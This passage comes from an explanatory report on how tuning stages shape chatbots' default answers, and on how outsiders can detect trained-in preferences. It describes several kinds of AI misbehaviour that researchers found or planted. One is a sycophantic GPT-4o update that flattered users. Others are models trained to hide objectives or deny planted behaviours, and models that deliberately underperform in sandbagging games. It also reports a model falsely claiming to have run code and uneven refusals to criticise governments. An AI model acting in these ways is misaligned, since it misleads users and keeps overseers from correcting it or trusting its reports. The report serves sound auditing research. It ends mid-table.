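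They argue that where the changes occur is more informative than how many there are. SFT changed the weights that contribute most to each matrix's strongest directions, whereas reinforcement learning mostly left them unchanged. Five reinforcement learning runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms also changed more of the same weights than chance would predict. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) finds less agreement between runs, with what look like random shortcuts that differ between models. It also finds most updates in the middle layers, whereas Mukherjee and colleagues found them spread evenly across layers. Almost all of this later evidence comes from training with verifiable rewards, so it may not hold for RLHF or DPO.

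Even an exact count of changed weights would be a poor guide to changes in behaviour. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using either SFT or reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. When the two methods reached equal performance on the new task, reinforcement learning had lowered scores on unrelated tests less. The KL divergence between the original and trained models' answers on the new task predicted the drop in those scores, explaining 71% of the variation in the language models and 96% in a small image-recognition experiment. Neither the size nor the sparsity of the weight changes consistently predicted the drop.

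In the image experiment, a network had to label a picture of a digit with any digit of the same parity, so many mixtures of labels were equally correct. Reinforcement learning moved the network to a mixture close to its original one, while SFT moved it to whichever mixture the training labels had. When the researchers calculated the correct mixture closest to the original and used it for SFT, the network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning's advantage therefore came from the answers the model learned to give, which is consistent with Mukherjee and colleagues' table.

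*SRFT* (2025) reports a matching pattern in mathematical reasoning. SFT moved a model's output probabilities further from the base model's than reinforcement learning did, and reinforcement learning after SFT moved them partly back. Staying close to the base model on these measures doesn't guarantee varied answers. Shenfeld and colleagues defined forgetting by scores on tests, most of which have right answers, and a model could keep those scores while dropping a minority view on a contested question.

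### Does tuning select or add?

Some researchers describe tuning as selection, meaning that the base model can already produce every behaviour of the finished chatbot and tuning only changes how often each one appears. The closed-form optimum fits this description because it makes disfavoured answers rarer without removing any, and it can't create an answer that had zero probability. Huang also proves both points in *Characterizing Output Distribution Shift under Preference Tuning under the Bradley-Terry Model*.

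The claim that a tuned model's answers were already possible in the base model is useful only if it means that the tuned model's usual *kinds* of answers turn up in a realistic number of samples from the base model. Possibility alone proves very little, because softmax gives every possible string of tokens a probability above zero, including proofs and poems that nobody has written yet. If a model gives each token of a particular 200-token answer a probability of 50%, the whole answer has a probability of about $10^{-60}$, and no practical amount of sampling would find it.

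*Echo Chamber* provides the best evidence for that version because it shows reinforcement learning picking one of the formats in a known set of pretraining data. The accuracy figures also fit. In the paper's main example, the model solved more problems on the first attempt after training, but by the end of training it solved slightly fewer at least once in 64 attempts. Olmo 3's improvement on school mathematics likewise came largely from problems that the base model could already solve sometimes. The small divergence late in DPO answers fits too, because the SFT model could already continue the new openings.

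Other results from the same experiments are harder to describe as a choice between existing habits. Zhao and colleagues pretrained one model on TinyGSM alone, which left only one format to choose, and reinforcement learning still made it more accurate. Models trained on school mathematics also improved on harder competition problems. Neither result rules out the selection view, though, because these models may have learned to favour their better solutions over their worse ones.

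But selection can produce behaviour that looks new. Suppose a base model checks its work in 1% of its answers and, independently, tries a second method in 1%. Both habits appear together in one answer in 10,000. If reinforcement learning raises each to 90% and they remain independent, they appear together in 81% of answers. Each round also samples from the updated model, so later rounds can reinforce combinations that would almost never have appeared at the start. At some point, whether training has selected a behaviour or added one depends on how rare a behaviour has to be before people call it new.

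The selection view is weakest when a model trains on answers it didn't generate. SFT can raise the probability of text the model would never have sampled, such as the reasoning that Olmo 3 learned from other models, and off-policy DPO can do the same. Likelihood displacement is a different kind of exception, because OLMo-1B could already answer "Yes" but no training label had marked that answer as preferred.

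On contested questions, most of the evidence so far fits the view that preference-based training selects among answers the model can already give. Base models are trained on arguments for every common position and can write any of them, so a new default stance requires no new ability. This description is incomplete because the other answers can also become harder to elicit, as they did when Llama-3.1 lost nearly all its steerability on Dierking and colleagues' multiple-choice questions.

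## Default answers observed in deployed chatbots

Researchers and journalists who test a finished chatbot can ask it questions and count the answers, but they rarely have the base model or a version from an earlier training stage for comparison. Several such tests in 2026 found strong default answers, but the causes are much harder to establish without that comparison.

### Advice that favours what already exists

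Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo tested 11 models for status quo bias, the tendency to prefer existing conditions over change. They wrote 7,548 queries about cars, recipes, home heating and climate-related policy and gave each to at least six models, for a total of 54,888 prompts.

ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes a controlled experiment using policy questions. In one example, a political staffer asks a chatbot whether to make wind turbines pause while birds migrate, which would reduce the emissions they save by 1%. The chatbot advises against it. When the pause is already policy and the staffer asks whether to repeal it, the same chatbot advises keeping it.

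The researchers wrote 24 such scenarios and tested each with trade-offs of every whole percentage from 1% to 100%, once with the plan described as new and once with it already in place. This produced 28,800 answers from six models. Another AI model sorted the answers into "proceed", "backtrack" and "unclear", and one of the researchers checked a sample by hand.

On average, the chatbots backed a plan about 70% of the time when it already existed and 34% of the time when it was new. The researchers also report that the odds of backing a plan were 7.5 times higher when it already existed. The two percentages give an odds ratio of about 4.5, so the larger figure presumably comes from a statistical model that compares versions of the same scenario. Only 6.2% of the variation depended on which chatbot was answering, and two newer models from 2026 showed the same pattern.

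Results outside policy were weaker. The chatbots were 4.1 times more likely to suggest an electric car to a user whose old car was electric. However, the researchers call this finding tentative, and a previous purchase is good evidence of what someone likes. Advice on recipes and heating showed no strong sign of the bias. According to the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026), the chatbots recommended electric cars more often to users in Norway than to users in Canada, but in both countries they recommended them less often than people there already buy them.

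The policy experiment clearly shows that framing changes the advice, but less clearly that a preference for the status quo is the reason. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes experiments in which models showed a stronger bias towards inaction than people do, and in which their answers also depended on whether the question was framed for a "yes" or a "no". In the turbine example, "no" rejects the new pause but keeps the existing one, so a model with a general lean towards "no" would appear to favour whatever is in place. Asking whether to keep the policy, so that "yes" preserves it, would distinguish this lean from a preference for the status quo. The advice might also reflect agreement with the user, since having a policy in place suggests that the user supports it. Some difference in the advice is also reasonable, because repealing a policy has drawbacks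 of its own.

Another possibility is that models copy human biases. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) found that showing a model a scientific report of a human bias changed the model's decisions, by about the same amount whether the report covered more than 10,000 people or fewer than 50. But without such a report, ChatGPT weighted losses only about 10% more heavily than gains. Psychologists have written a great deal about people's aversion to losses, so training on text about a bias doesn't seem to be enough to give a model a strong form of it by default.

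### One-sided political answers

In *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) reported a Washington Post test of the models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and other chatbots. The Post used more than two dozen questions that researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford had written to resemble what people might ask. Each model had to answer in no more than 30 words, at a ninth-grade reading level and without using the first person. A reporter marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. The Post also asked every question five times and had an OpenAI model sort the answers. Its sorting matched the reporter's in 98% of cases.

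OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one. It supported abolishing the electoral college, raising taxes on the wealthy and single-payer health care. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of its answers and only the left-leaning side in the other 7%, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Grok, from Elon Musk's SpaceX, gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it gave wholly left-leaning answers more often than right-leaning ones. Even Arya, which the right-wing social network Gab advertises as built on conservative principles, gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones.

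OpenAI said it couldn't replicate the findings, and Google said it couldn't replicate Gemini's one-sided answers. Anthropic objected that the test doesn't reflect how most people use Claude, which usually has more room for context. The word limit is a weakness. Gemini's answers show that both sides can fit in 30 words, but models may differ in what they leave out when space is short. Repeating the questions with several word limits would show how much of the slant remains. The Post also sent its own instructions to the models through an API, an interface for software, so it didn't test ChatGPT as users see it. Because those instructions prescribed a style, the results aren't quite default answers by this report's definition.

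In the earlier Dartmouth and Stanford study, 10,000 Americans judged answers from older models and preferred neutral answers even to answers that matched their own party. Preference-based training on a representative group like this should have pushed a model towards neutral answers like Gemini's. This gives some reason to doubt that raters preferred left-leaning answers and training amplified their preference. However, developers' paid raters may have different tastes, and the one-sided answers may come from another stage.

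How a user phrases a request also affects how much of a model's own position appears. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) asked six models 220 contested questions, on topics from student debt to the choice between two software designs. Each model first had to choose a side. When told to argue a given side, all six did so at nearly full strength, with almost no trace of their own choice. But when a user described a real decision, mentioned a leaning and asked for advice, all six moved towards the side they had chosen. On public policy, some models went along with the user, some pressed their own view and some abstained.

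### Refusals to criticise governments

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested whether models are more reluctant to criticise governments that punish criticism. The Board is a body of outside experts that rules on Meta's content decisions. In March 2026, researchers put seven requests to 10 models from six companies. The requests concerned five places that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). Researchers made each request five times for each of four targets per place, such as a named leader or the government as a whole, and obtained 13,524 usable answers. Automatic classifiers identified the refusals and agreed with human reviewers on 97% of a separate sample.

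| Request | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| A critical protest flyer or limerick | 14% | 34% |
| A yes-or-no opinion | 41% | 41% |
| An argument for violence, or satire depicting or endorsing it | 94% | 92% |

Only the requests for flyers and limericks showed a clear gap in refusal rates between permissive and restrictive places, and its size depended heavily on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 16% of these requests for permissive places and 59% for restrictive ones. Llama 4 Maverick refused none for permissive places and 30% for restrictive ones, and Grok 4 Fast refused none for either.

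Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all five requested flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, but none against Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince or the king of Thailand. When refusing, it sometimes wrote that it couldn't criticise any political leader, although it wrote the flyers against Trump and Charles. The Board warns that a model's explanation of a refusal isn't reliable evidence of the cause.

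When the models did give opinions, they were more likely to say there were no good reasons to protest against restrictive governments than against permissive ones. The reason was often caution, as 57% of these answers about restrictive governments mentioned risk, compared with 12% of the equivalent answers about permissive ones.

Taiwan is an exception to the Board's main comparison between restrictive and permissive places. Although Taiwan protects free speech, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests for flyers and limericks about it, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places. This wouldn't be expected if the model had absorbed each country's speech laws, but it could happen if the model had learned to treat anything connected with China as delicate. With only ten places in the study, it is hard to separate the effect of a law from that of a sensitive subject. The odds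 of refusal were 8.6 times higher for restrictive places, but this estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 27.

### Similar answers from different companies

If many companies' models share a default answer, users can't escape it by switching chatbots. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), the best-known argument that models do share defaults, claims that they give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests and that this could threaten human creativity in the long term. In its main example, it describes the models' answers to the prompt "Write a metaphor involving time" as falling into just two clusters.

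In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined that example using four methods, including having language models label what each answer compared time to. They couldn't find the two clusters with any of them.

Schaeffer and colleagues also object to the baseline in *Artificial Hivemind*, which compares the similarity of answers to one prompt with the similarity of answers to unrelated prompts. Two metaphors about time, even by different people, will nearly always be more alike than a metaphor about time and a recipe for soup. They conclude that much of the reported similarity comes from answering the same prompt. Some similarity remained after they allowed for this, and they leave open whether the hivemind is real. Many people's answers to the same prompt would be a more informative baseline.

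They also dispute the conclusion that only changes in training can help, because changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied. Zhang and colleagues also got more varied answers by asking for several answers with their probabilities.

Other evidence suggests that agreement between companies' models depends on the subject. The choice of model made little difference in the Waterloo policy test but a large one in the Post's political test, where OpenAI's model usually took one side and Google's usually gave both. In Jang and colleagues' random-number test, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 each concentrated their answers on a different number.

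### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The sycophantic version of GPT-4o is the best-documented case of a developer tracing a changed default to its training. OpenAI released an update that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. It withdrew the update within days and published two explanations. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training and the decision to release the update.

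OpenAI makes such updates with SFT followed by reinforcement learning. The reward signals measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave), and whether users like it. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the result is consistent with the theorem that RLHF amplifies traits that correlate with high reward.

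Adding a new reward signal can reverse a model's default answer even if the old signal's scores stay the same. In an invented example, the main reward gives an honest correction 1.0 and a flattering answer 0.6, while users' ratings give the correction 0.4 and the flattering answer 1.0. If the main reward has 80% of the weight and users' ratings have 20%, the correction scores higher, 0.88 to 0.68. If each has half the weight, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.80 to 0.70.

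OpenAI's standard evaluations before the release mostly looked good, and users seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which gives it to a small share of them. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though their concerns were more about tone and style. No test before deployment measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the positive results over the testers' doubts, which it later called the wrong decision. Its A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the update's training had newly used the same kind of feedback as a reward, so a model that had learned to win approval through flattery could be expected to do well on them.

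The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored early usage and user feedback over the following two days, and by Sunday the problem was clear. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before the user's message. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about a day.

OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said it would block a launch over behavioural faults even if A/B tests looked good. It also promised to run a trial phase for volunteers, give more weight to long-term satisfaction, and announce even subtle updates.

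These accounts establish that the update changed the default, but they are less conclusive about which part of the update was responsible. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says that fresher data and changes to memory may have contributed. It hasn't published a comparison with a model trained the same way but without the ratings.

### The spread of the goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models began to use goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in their metaphors. The use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1. It rose again with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI began looking for the source.

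ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of its responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere. Nerdy's system prompt asked for playful language, which could explain part of the difference. OpenAI therefore compared answers to the same tasks during reinforcement learning, some that mentioned the creatures and some that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

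Training applied this reward only with the Nerdy prompt, but the habit spread to ordinary answers. OpenAI tracked goblin mentions over the course of training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. Model-written answers containing the creatures then entered the SFT data for later models. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins even more than GPT-5.4 did.

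OpenAI removed the reward and filtered mentions of the creatures out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training by then. OpenAI also gave Codex, its coding agent, an instruction to suppress these mentions.

Comparing training stages within one model can miss a cause in an earlier model. A reward started the goblin habit, and SFT helped carry it into later models. Someone who compared GPT-5.5's base model with its SFT version might have found that the habit first appeared after SFT and concluded that preference-based training had nothing to do with it.

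### Why an answer seldom reveals its cause

A chatbot's model name can mislead outside observers because the same name can cover different versions. A researcher who used ChatGPT to test GPT-4o every few days in late April 2025 could have tested the old version, a sycophantic update, the update with a new system prompt, and then the old version again. OpenAI hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

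The Oversight Board's finding on flyers and limericks shows how many explanations can fit one result:

| Possible cause | How it could produce the gap in refusals | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Articles about restrictive countries link criticism with arrest | The base model and the finished model on the same requests |
| SFT data | Example answers refuse such requests, perhaps because an older chatbot wrote them | The versions before and after SFT, and a search of the data |
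| Preference data | Raters or AI judges favour caution where protest is dangerous | The versions before and after that stage, and reward scores for one flyer with only the leader's name changed |
| System prompt | Hidden instructions tell the model to respect local laws | The same model without the instructions |
| Web search | The chatbot repeats cautious pages that it finds | The same requests with search turned off |
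| Silent update | Requests about different countries reach different versions | A fixed version, with the requests in random order |

The Board's design makes the last three unlikely. Its researchers supplied their own short system prompt, turned off the cloud companies' content filters, and sent the requests through APIs, which normally don't search the web unless the customer asks. They completed the queries within a month, many on date-stamped versions of the models. But the design can't separate the three training stages, and the Board says it can't determine the cause.

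Some evidence suggests that pretraining text influences default answers. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes a separate study in *Nature*. When researchers asked ChatGPT in English whether China is a democracy, it answered that China isn't generally considered one, but when they asked in Chinese, it answered that this depends on the definition. The researchers attribute such differences to text that governments have influenced, though they found no evidence of a deliberate attempt to influence chatbots. Differences in tuning data between languages could have a similar effect.

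The Board suggests that weak differences may come from associations in the training data, and more consistent behaviour from later alignment. This is plausible because tuning often turns a slight tendency into a near-certain answer. But both supervised fine-tuning and preference-based training can do this, so consistency alone doesn't show which stage caused the behaviour.

An outsider could investigate Llama 4 Maverick further, because Meta has published its base model. If the base model, given a few example flyers, already avoided criticising the king of Thailand, pretraining would be a likely source. If it criticised all the leaders equally, a later stage must have introduced the gap. If it criticised the king slightly less often than other leaders, and the tuned model firmly refused to, that would suggest that both pretraining and later training contributed. To separate the effects of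 SFT from those of preference-based training, the researcher would also need the version saved after SFT but before preference-based training. Olmo 3's developers publish that version, so testing the Board's requests on Olmo 3 could show which stage creates such a gap in that model, if one appears. That wouldn't settle the question for Claude, whose base model isn't public.

Without such comparisons, a motive for shaping a chatbot's answers isn't enough to establish what caused them. The Decoder notes that Grok took only right-leaning positions on trans rights in the Post's test, which matches Musk's public views, and suggests that someone deliberately intervened. That may well be right, since Grok leaned left on many other topics. But the answers aren't enough to determine whether the intervention was in the SFT examples, the rewards or somewhere else, or to rule out an accident of the data.

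### What developers disclose about intended defaults

Developers' published aims help distinguish faults from deliberate choices. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, so the update failed by OpenAI's own standard. Anthropic says it trains Claude to be politically even-handed, which may explain why its models tended to decline the Board's requests for opinions and offer several perspectives instead. xAI, the company behind Grok, says it aims to maximise users' control, and Grok 4 Fast almost never refused to give an opinion. The Board concludes that the developers' choices probably have a strong influence on these answers.

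Readers can't tell from a company's stated aim how often a model meets it, or which training data and rewards shaped the result. OpenAI told the Post that ChatGPT is objective by default and that it works to measure and reduce political bias, but the Post found one-sided answers to four in five questions. Both could be true if OpenAI tests longer answers, other questions or the full ChatGPT product. To resolve the difference, outsiders would need to run both tests on the same version, with the same system prompt and answer length.

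Bias tests also cover only the faults someone thought to look for, as the missing test for sycophancy showed. A test of political balance might miss a lean towards existing policies, because the left and the right each defend some of them. To find faults its tests miss, OpenAI has AI judges search past conversations, where users' settings allow it, for signs that someone became more upset as the exchange went on. This search is less likely to catch a chatbot that pleases people with bad advice than one that distresses them.

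*Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about companies that secretly train models to give ideologically distorted answers to factual questions. A model's answers alone could show that it is slanted, but to show that a company trained it that way on purpose, the Commission would need internal records such as the instructions to raters, the reward signals and the training data.

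## Tests of whether outsiders can detect a trained-in preference

Suppose 50% of a chatbot's answers about a city car ban support it, and an update raises that share to 55%. Each supporting answer can be sensible and well argued, and the old version could have written it too. No single conversation reveals the update, so anyone looking for it has to compare the distributions of answers from the old and new versions.

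### How many answers a tester needs

If the tester already knows which question to ask, this is a standard problem in statistics. The number of independent answers to collect from each version is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the old and new shares. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real change of this size. For 50% and 55%, $n$ is about 1,560. The gap is squared, so small shifts take far more answers than large ones:

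| Change in the share of supporting answers | Answers from each version |
|---|---|
| 50% to 90% | 17 |
| 50% to 60% | 385 |
| 50% to 55% | 1,560 |
| 50% to 55%, on any one of 1,000 questions | 4,770 to each question |
| 50% to 55%, but only for one user in ten | 157,000 |

The last two rows are closer to a real audit, in which the tester doesn't know the topic and has to ask about many. At the 5% level, 1,000 questions on which the model's answers hadn't changed would produce about 50 false alarms. Keeping the chance of any false alarm at 5% requires a stricter threshold for each question and a total of nearly 4.8 million answers from each version.

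The final row describes a shift that depends on context. If the chatbot changes its advice only for users who mention owning a shop, and they make up a tenth of the sample, the overall share moves by half a percentage point. A tester who thought to look at shop owners separately would again need only 1,560 answers, all from that group.

Repeating one prompt 1,560 times gives a precise figure for that prompt, but Jang and colleagues found that rewording a question can change the answers considerably. Both versions of the model should therefore get the same varied set of wordings, or a difference between wordings may look like a change in the model. Signs that a prompt is a test may also make a model answer differently from how it answers users, and collecting more test answers doesn't correct for this.

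### Detecting that a model has changed

Outsiders can more easily detect whether the model behind an interface has changed at all. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) compares a sample from a provider's API with one from a reference copy of the model, using a statistical test to check whether both could have come from the same distribution. *You've Changed* (2025) compares how features of the text are distributed in two sets of answers, so a tester without a reference copy could compare new answers with ones saved earlier.

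*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs much less data because it uses prompts for which the most likely first tokens of the reply are almost exactly tied. The method examines only the first token and sets the temperature as low as the provider allows. Suppose two tokens are tied and an update raises the raw score of one by 0.05. At a temperature of 1, that token's share rises from 50% to 51.2%, and detecting the change would take about 25,000 answers from each version. At a temperature of 0.01, its share rises to 99.3%, and a few answers are enough.

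To find such prompts, the researchers send very short inputs three times each and keep those whose replies differ. They store 50 replies to each of five prompts and later compare them with three new replies to each. When two replies to a prompt are equally likely, three samples will all match by chance a quarter of the time, so testing a single prompt would raise many false alarms. Averaging the TV distance over five prompts makes false alarms rarer.

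The researchers tested the method on nine open models that they had modified in known ways. They measured AUC, the chance that a test scores a changed model higher than an unchanged one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their method reached 0.90, and hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The next-best method that uses only answers reached 0.61 at about the same cost. Even after a single step of fine-tuning, the AUC was 0.87.

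They also watched 53 live endpoints (an endpoint is one model at one provider) for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. One provider's changelog confirmed that it had replaced a Mistral model with a different one twice the size. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) uses a method that needs token probabilities, which many providers don't reveal. It tracked 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of which affected open-weight models, whose users might expect stability.

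*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could evade such tests by recognising unusual prompts and sending them to the model it claims to serve. Its proposed test uses ordinary-looking queries instead, but applies to open-weight models, where the tester can run a genuine copy for comparison.

New hardware, compressed weights, an edited system prompt and preference-based training can all trigger these alarms, so a tester can't tell from an alarm alone whether any default answer has changed. An alarm is still a good reason to rerun a fixed set of questions. To describe the change, a tester can have a language model read answers from both versions and list the differences. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) found that this works about as well as a method that reads the models'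 internal features.

### Searching with answers alone

To measure how well auditors detect hidden preferences, researchers need a model whose hidden preference they already know. They train a preference into a model, then have people or AI agents look for it. They call this model a "model organism", by analogy with laboratory mice.

In 2025 Marks and colleagues ran the best-known game of this kind. They gave a model 52 false beliefs about what reward models score highly, such as recipes containing chocolate, and trained it to hide that it was aiming for high scores. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the hidden objective. The teams' methods included inspecting the model's internal features. All four teams examined the same model, so the result doesn't measure how often teams raise false alarms.

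A later game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), did include harmless models, and the auditors had to distinguish them from models that deliberately underperformed on certain tests. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) reports that the auditing team classified only one of five models correctly. Sandbagging isn't a preference, but the game shows how much harder the task becomes when some of the models are harmless.

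Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent, which let them run thousands of audits. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, scepticism about AI regulation and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. Varying the training gave them 56 models, and the agent audited each one 16 times with each set of tools.

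The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with only a chat interface. A run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right, and every model had something to find. An auditor who published all ten guesses would usually be wrong about most of them, so the benchmark measures how well an agent can list plausible suspicions more than how well it can settle on the right one.

The agent's success also depended heavily on the behaviour. It detected a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, because that concern appears in many ordinary answers. In one group of models, the agent detected scepticism about AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs, because the models showed it only when discussing specific legislation.

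The best tools still used only text, but they required control over the raw prompt, which an ordinary chat window doesn't offer. In the most successful one, a helper model wrote many varied openings, which the audited model continued outside the usual chat format. This raised the success rate to 58.0%. A similar tool had the models write the user's side of the conversation. One model, which gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, kept inventing users who worked there. With this tool, the agent found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, whereas it had rarely found it by chatting.

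Auditors who don't know what a trained-in preference is about can miss it entirely. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), the hand-checked detection rate was zero when auditors didn't know whom the model favoured, and only modestly higher when they did.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

An auditor who has the earlier version of a model can look for what changed instead of guessing what might be wrong. In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) planted a preference for owls in one copy of a small Llama model and a preference for the soft drink Fanta in another. They gave a teacher model a hidden instruction to favour one or the other, then trained a student model to match the teacher's token probabilities on unrelated text. The finished models stated their preference when asked about animals or drinks but almost never mentioned it elsewhere.

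The researchers first had Petri, an AI agent that probes a model in many conversations, audit the models through their answers. They then used the models' token probabilities to amplify the difference from the earlier version. To do this, they attached a small set of trainable values to the earlier model and trained only those values to imitate the suspect on 5,000 ordinary prompts. So few values can't reproduce every difference, so they tend to capture the most consistent one. The imitation mentioned Fanta far more freely than the suspect did, and Petri audited the imitation instead. The table gives the share of sessions in which Petri named the right preference:

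| Model and preference | Auditing the suspect's answers | Auditing the amplified copy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, owls | 37% | 70% |
| Llama, Fanta | 33% | 100% |
| Qwen, owls | 12% | 40% |
| Qwen, Fanta | 8% | 47% |

Imitations with more trainable parameters learned the preference equally well, but they also learned when not to reveal it. Petri detected the preference for Fanta in only 47% of sessions with them.

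Repeating a weak audit isn't a substitute for a stronger one. At a 37% success rate per session, five independent sessions would include at least one success 90% of the time, but an auditor who doesn't know the answer can't tell which session got it right. These figures also don't measure false alarms. Measuring those would require running the same procedure on a model with a harmless update, because the method could also amplify differences between that model and its earlier version.

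The preferences in this experiment may suit the method unusually well. They were planted through a hidden prompt, and the amplifier's trainable values act on the model much as a prompt does. Talaei and colleagues expect weaker results when a bias is spread over many small changes, and they name political framing as a case they haven't tested. A shift in stance after ordinary preference training could well be spread out in this way.

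Kocher and colleagues' method, Diff Mining, requires no training. It runs the earlier and later models on about 1,000 passages of ordinary web text and records, at each position, the 100 tokens whose scores rose most. The tokens that appear most often in these lists are clues to what the model learned. On an open copy of the model from Marks and colleagues' game, the top tokens included "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language) and "decimal". Kocher and colleagues could connect the tokens to at least a third of the 52 planted beliefs.

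However, the researchers already had the list of beliefs when they made these connections. An auditor without that list could conclude little from seeing "math" or "Tech" among the top tokens, and *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* cautions that success after the answers are known is weak evidence that a blind audit would work. The choice of text also matters, since a planted belief about colour words in Spanish answers surfaced only when the researchers used Spanish or multilingual passages. For a contested question, a list of tokens might reveal the topic but not which side the model now takes.

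An auditor with access to the weights can compare the models' internal activations, the numbers they compute while processing text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) did this for 33 models with planted facts or behaviours in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They averaged the difference in activations over the first few tokens of random web pages, translated it into words, and gave the result to an AI agent. The agent identified the broad aim of the training for 91% of the models after at most five exchanges with each. An agent that had only the models' answers identified it for 39%, after up to 50 exchanges with each.

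### Testing a named suspicion

Auditors who already suspect a particular behaviour can use more targeted tests. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, fine-tune a model on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour while allowing only a small part of its trainable parameters to change, usually 3% to 25%. A model that already has the behaviour in hidden form should learn it faster than one that doesn't. If all the parameters can change, both models learn it and the difference disappears.

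In the first test, five models misbehaved only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review their answers. One ignored flaws in the user's reasoning, and another left out obvious risks. Each had a control model without the hidden behaviour. Ten kinds of manipulative prompt drew out the behaviour equally often from the models and their controls, but limited fine-tuning distinguished all five models from their controls. It also distinguished models with seven of the AuditBench behaviours from an unaltered Qwen model, although the researchers had chosen those seven partly because they were already clearly visible.

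The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. Fine-tuning only 5% of its parameters produced 64% of the level of false claims that fine-tuning all of them did. The figure was zero for angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, which an extensive search had not found in the model. Such controls guard against false alarms, but the study doesn't establish how often an auditor would wrongly flag a model, and Kane and colleagues haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit. The auditor also needs permission to fine-tune the model.

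*Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss* (Amram, 2026) describes a test that needs only the suspect model's answers and a base model that the auditor runs separately. The auditor writes two short descriptions of an assistant, for instance one that secretly wants to harm the user and one that doesn't. The auditor then uses the base model to compute the probability of each answer under each description, and sums the log-ratios of the two probabilities over many answers.

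Amram instructed Olmo 3 to secretly wish to do harm but behave helpfully, then removed every answer that looked suspicious. Using 30 of the remaining answers, the test distinguished this model from one with no special instructions with an AUC of 0.94. GPT-4.1, shown both sets of instructions and asked which had produced the answers, did no better than guessing (0.48). A set of individually harmless answers can therefore carry evidence that a reader would miss. But the intention came from a prompt, not from training, and the auditor had to think of it before testing for it. The test was also weaker on some comparisons, scoring 0.70 when separating an owl-loving model's number sequences from those of a model with no special instructions.

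### What more access adds

Success rates from different studies aren't comparable, since the planted behaviours, the models and the definitions of success all differ. The fair comparisons are between levels of access to the same models:

| Models | Answers from ordinary chat | With more access |
|---|---|---|
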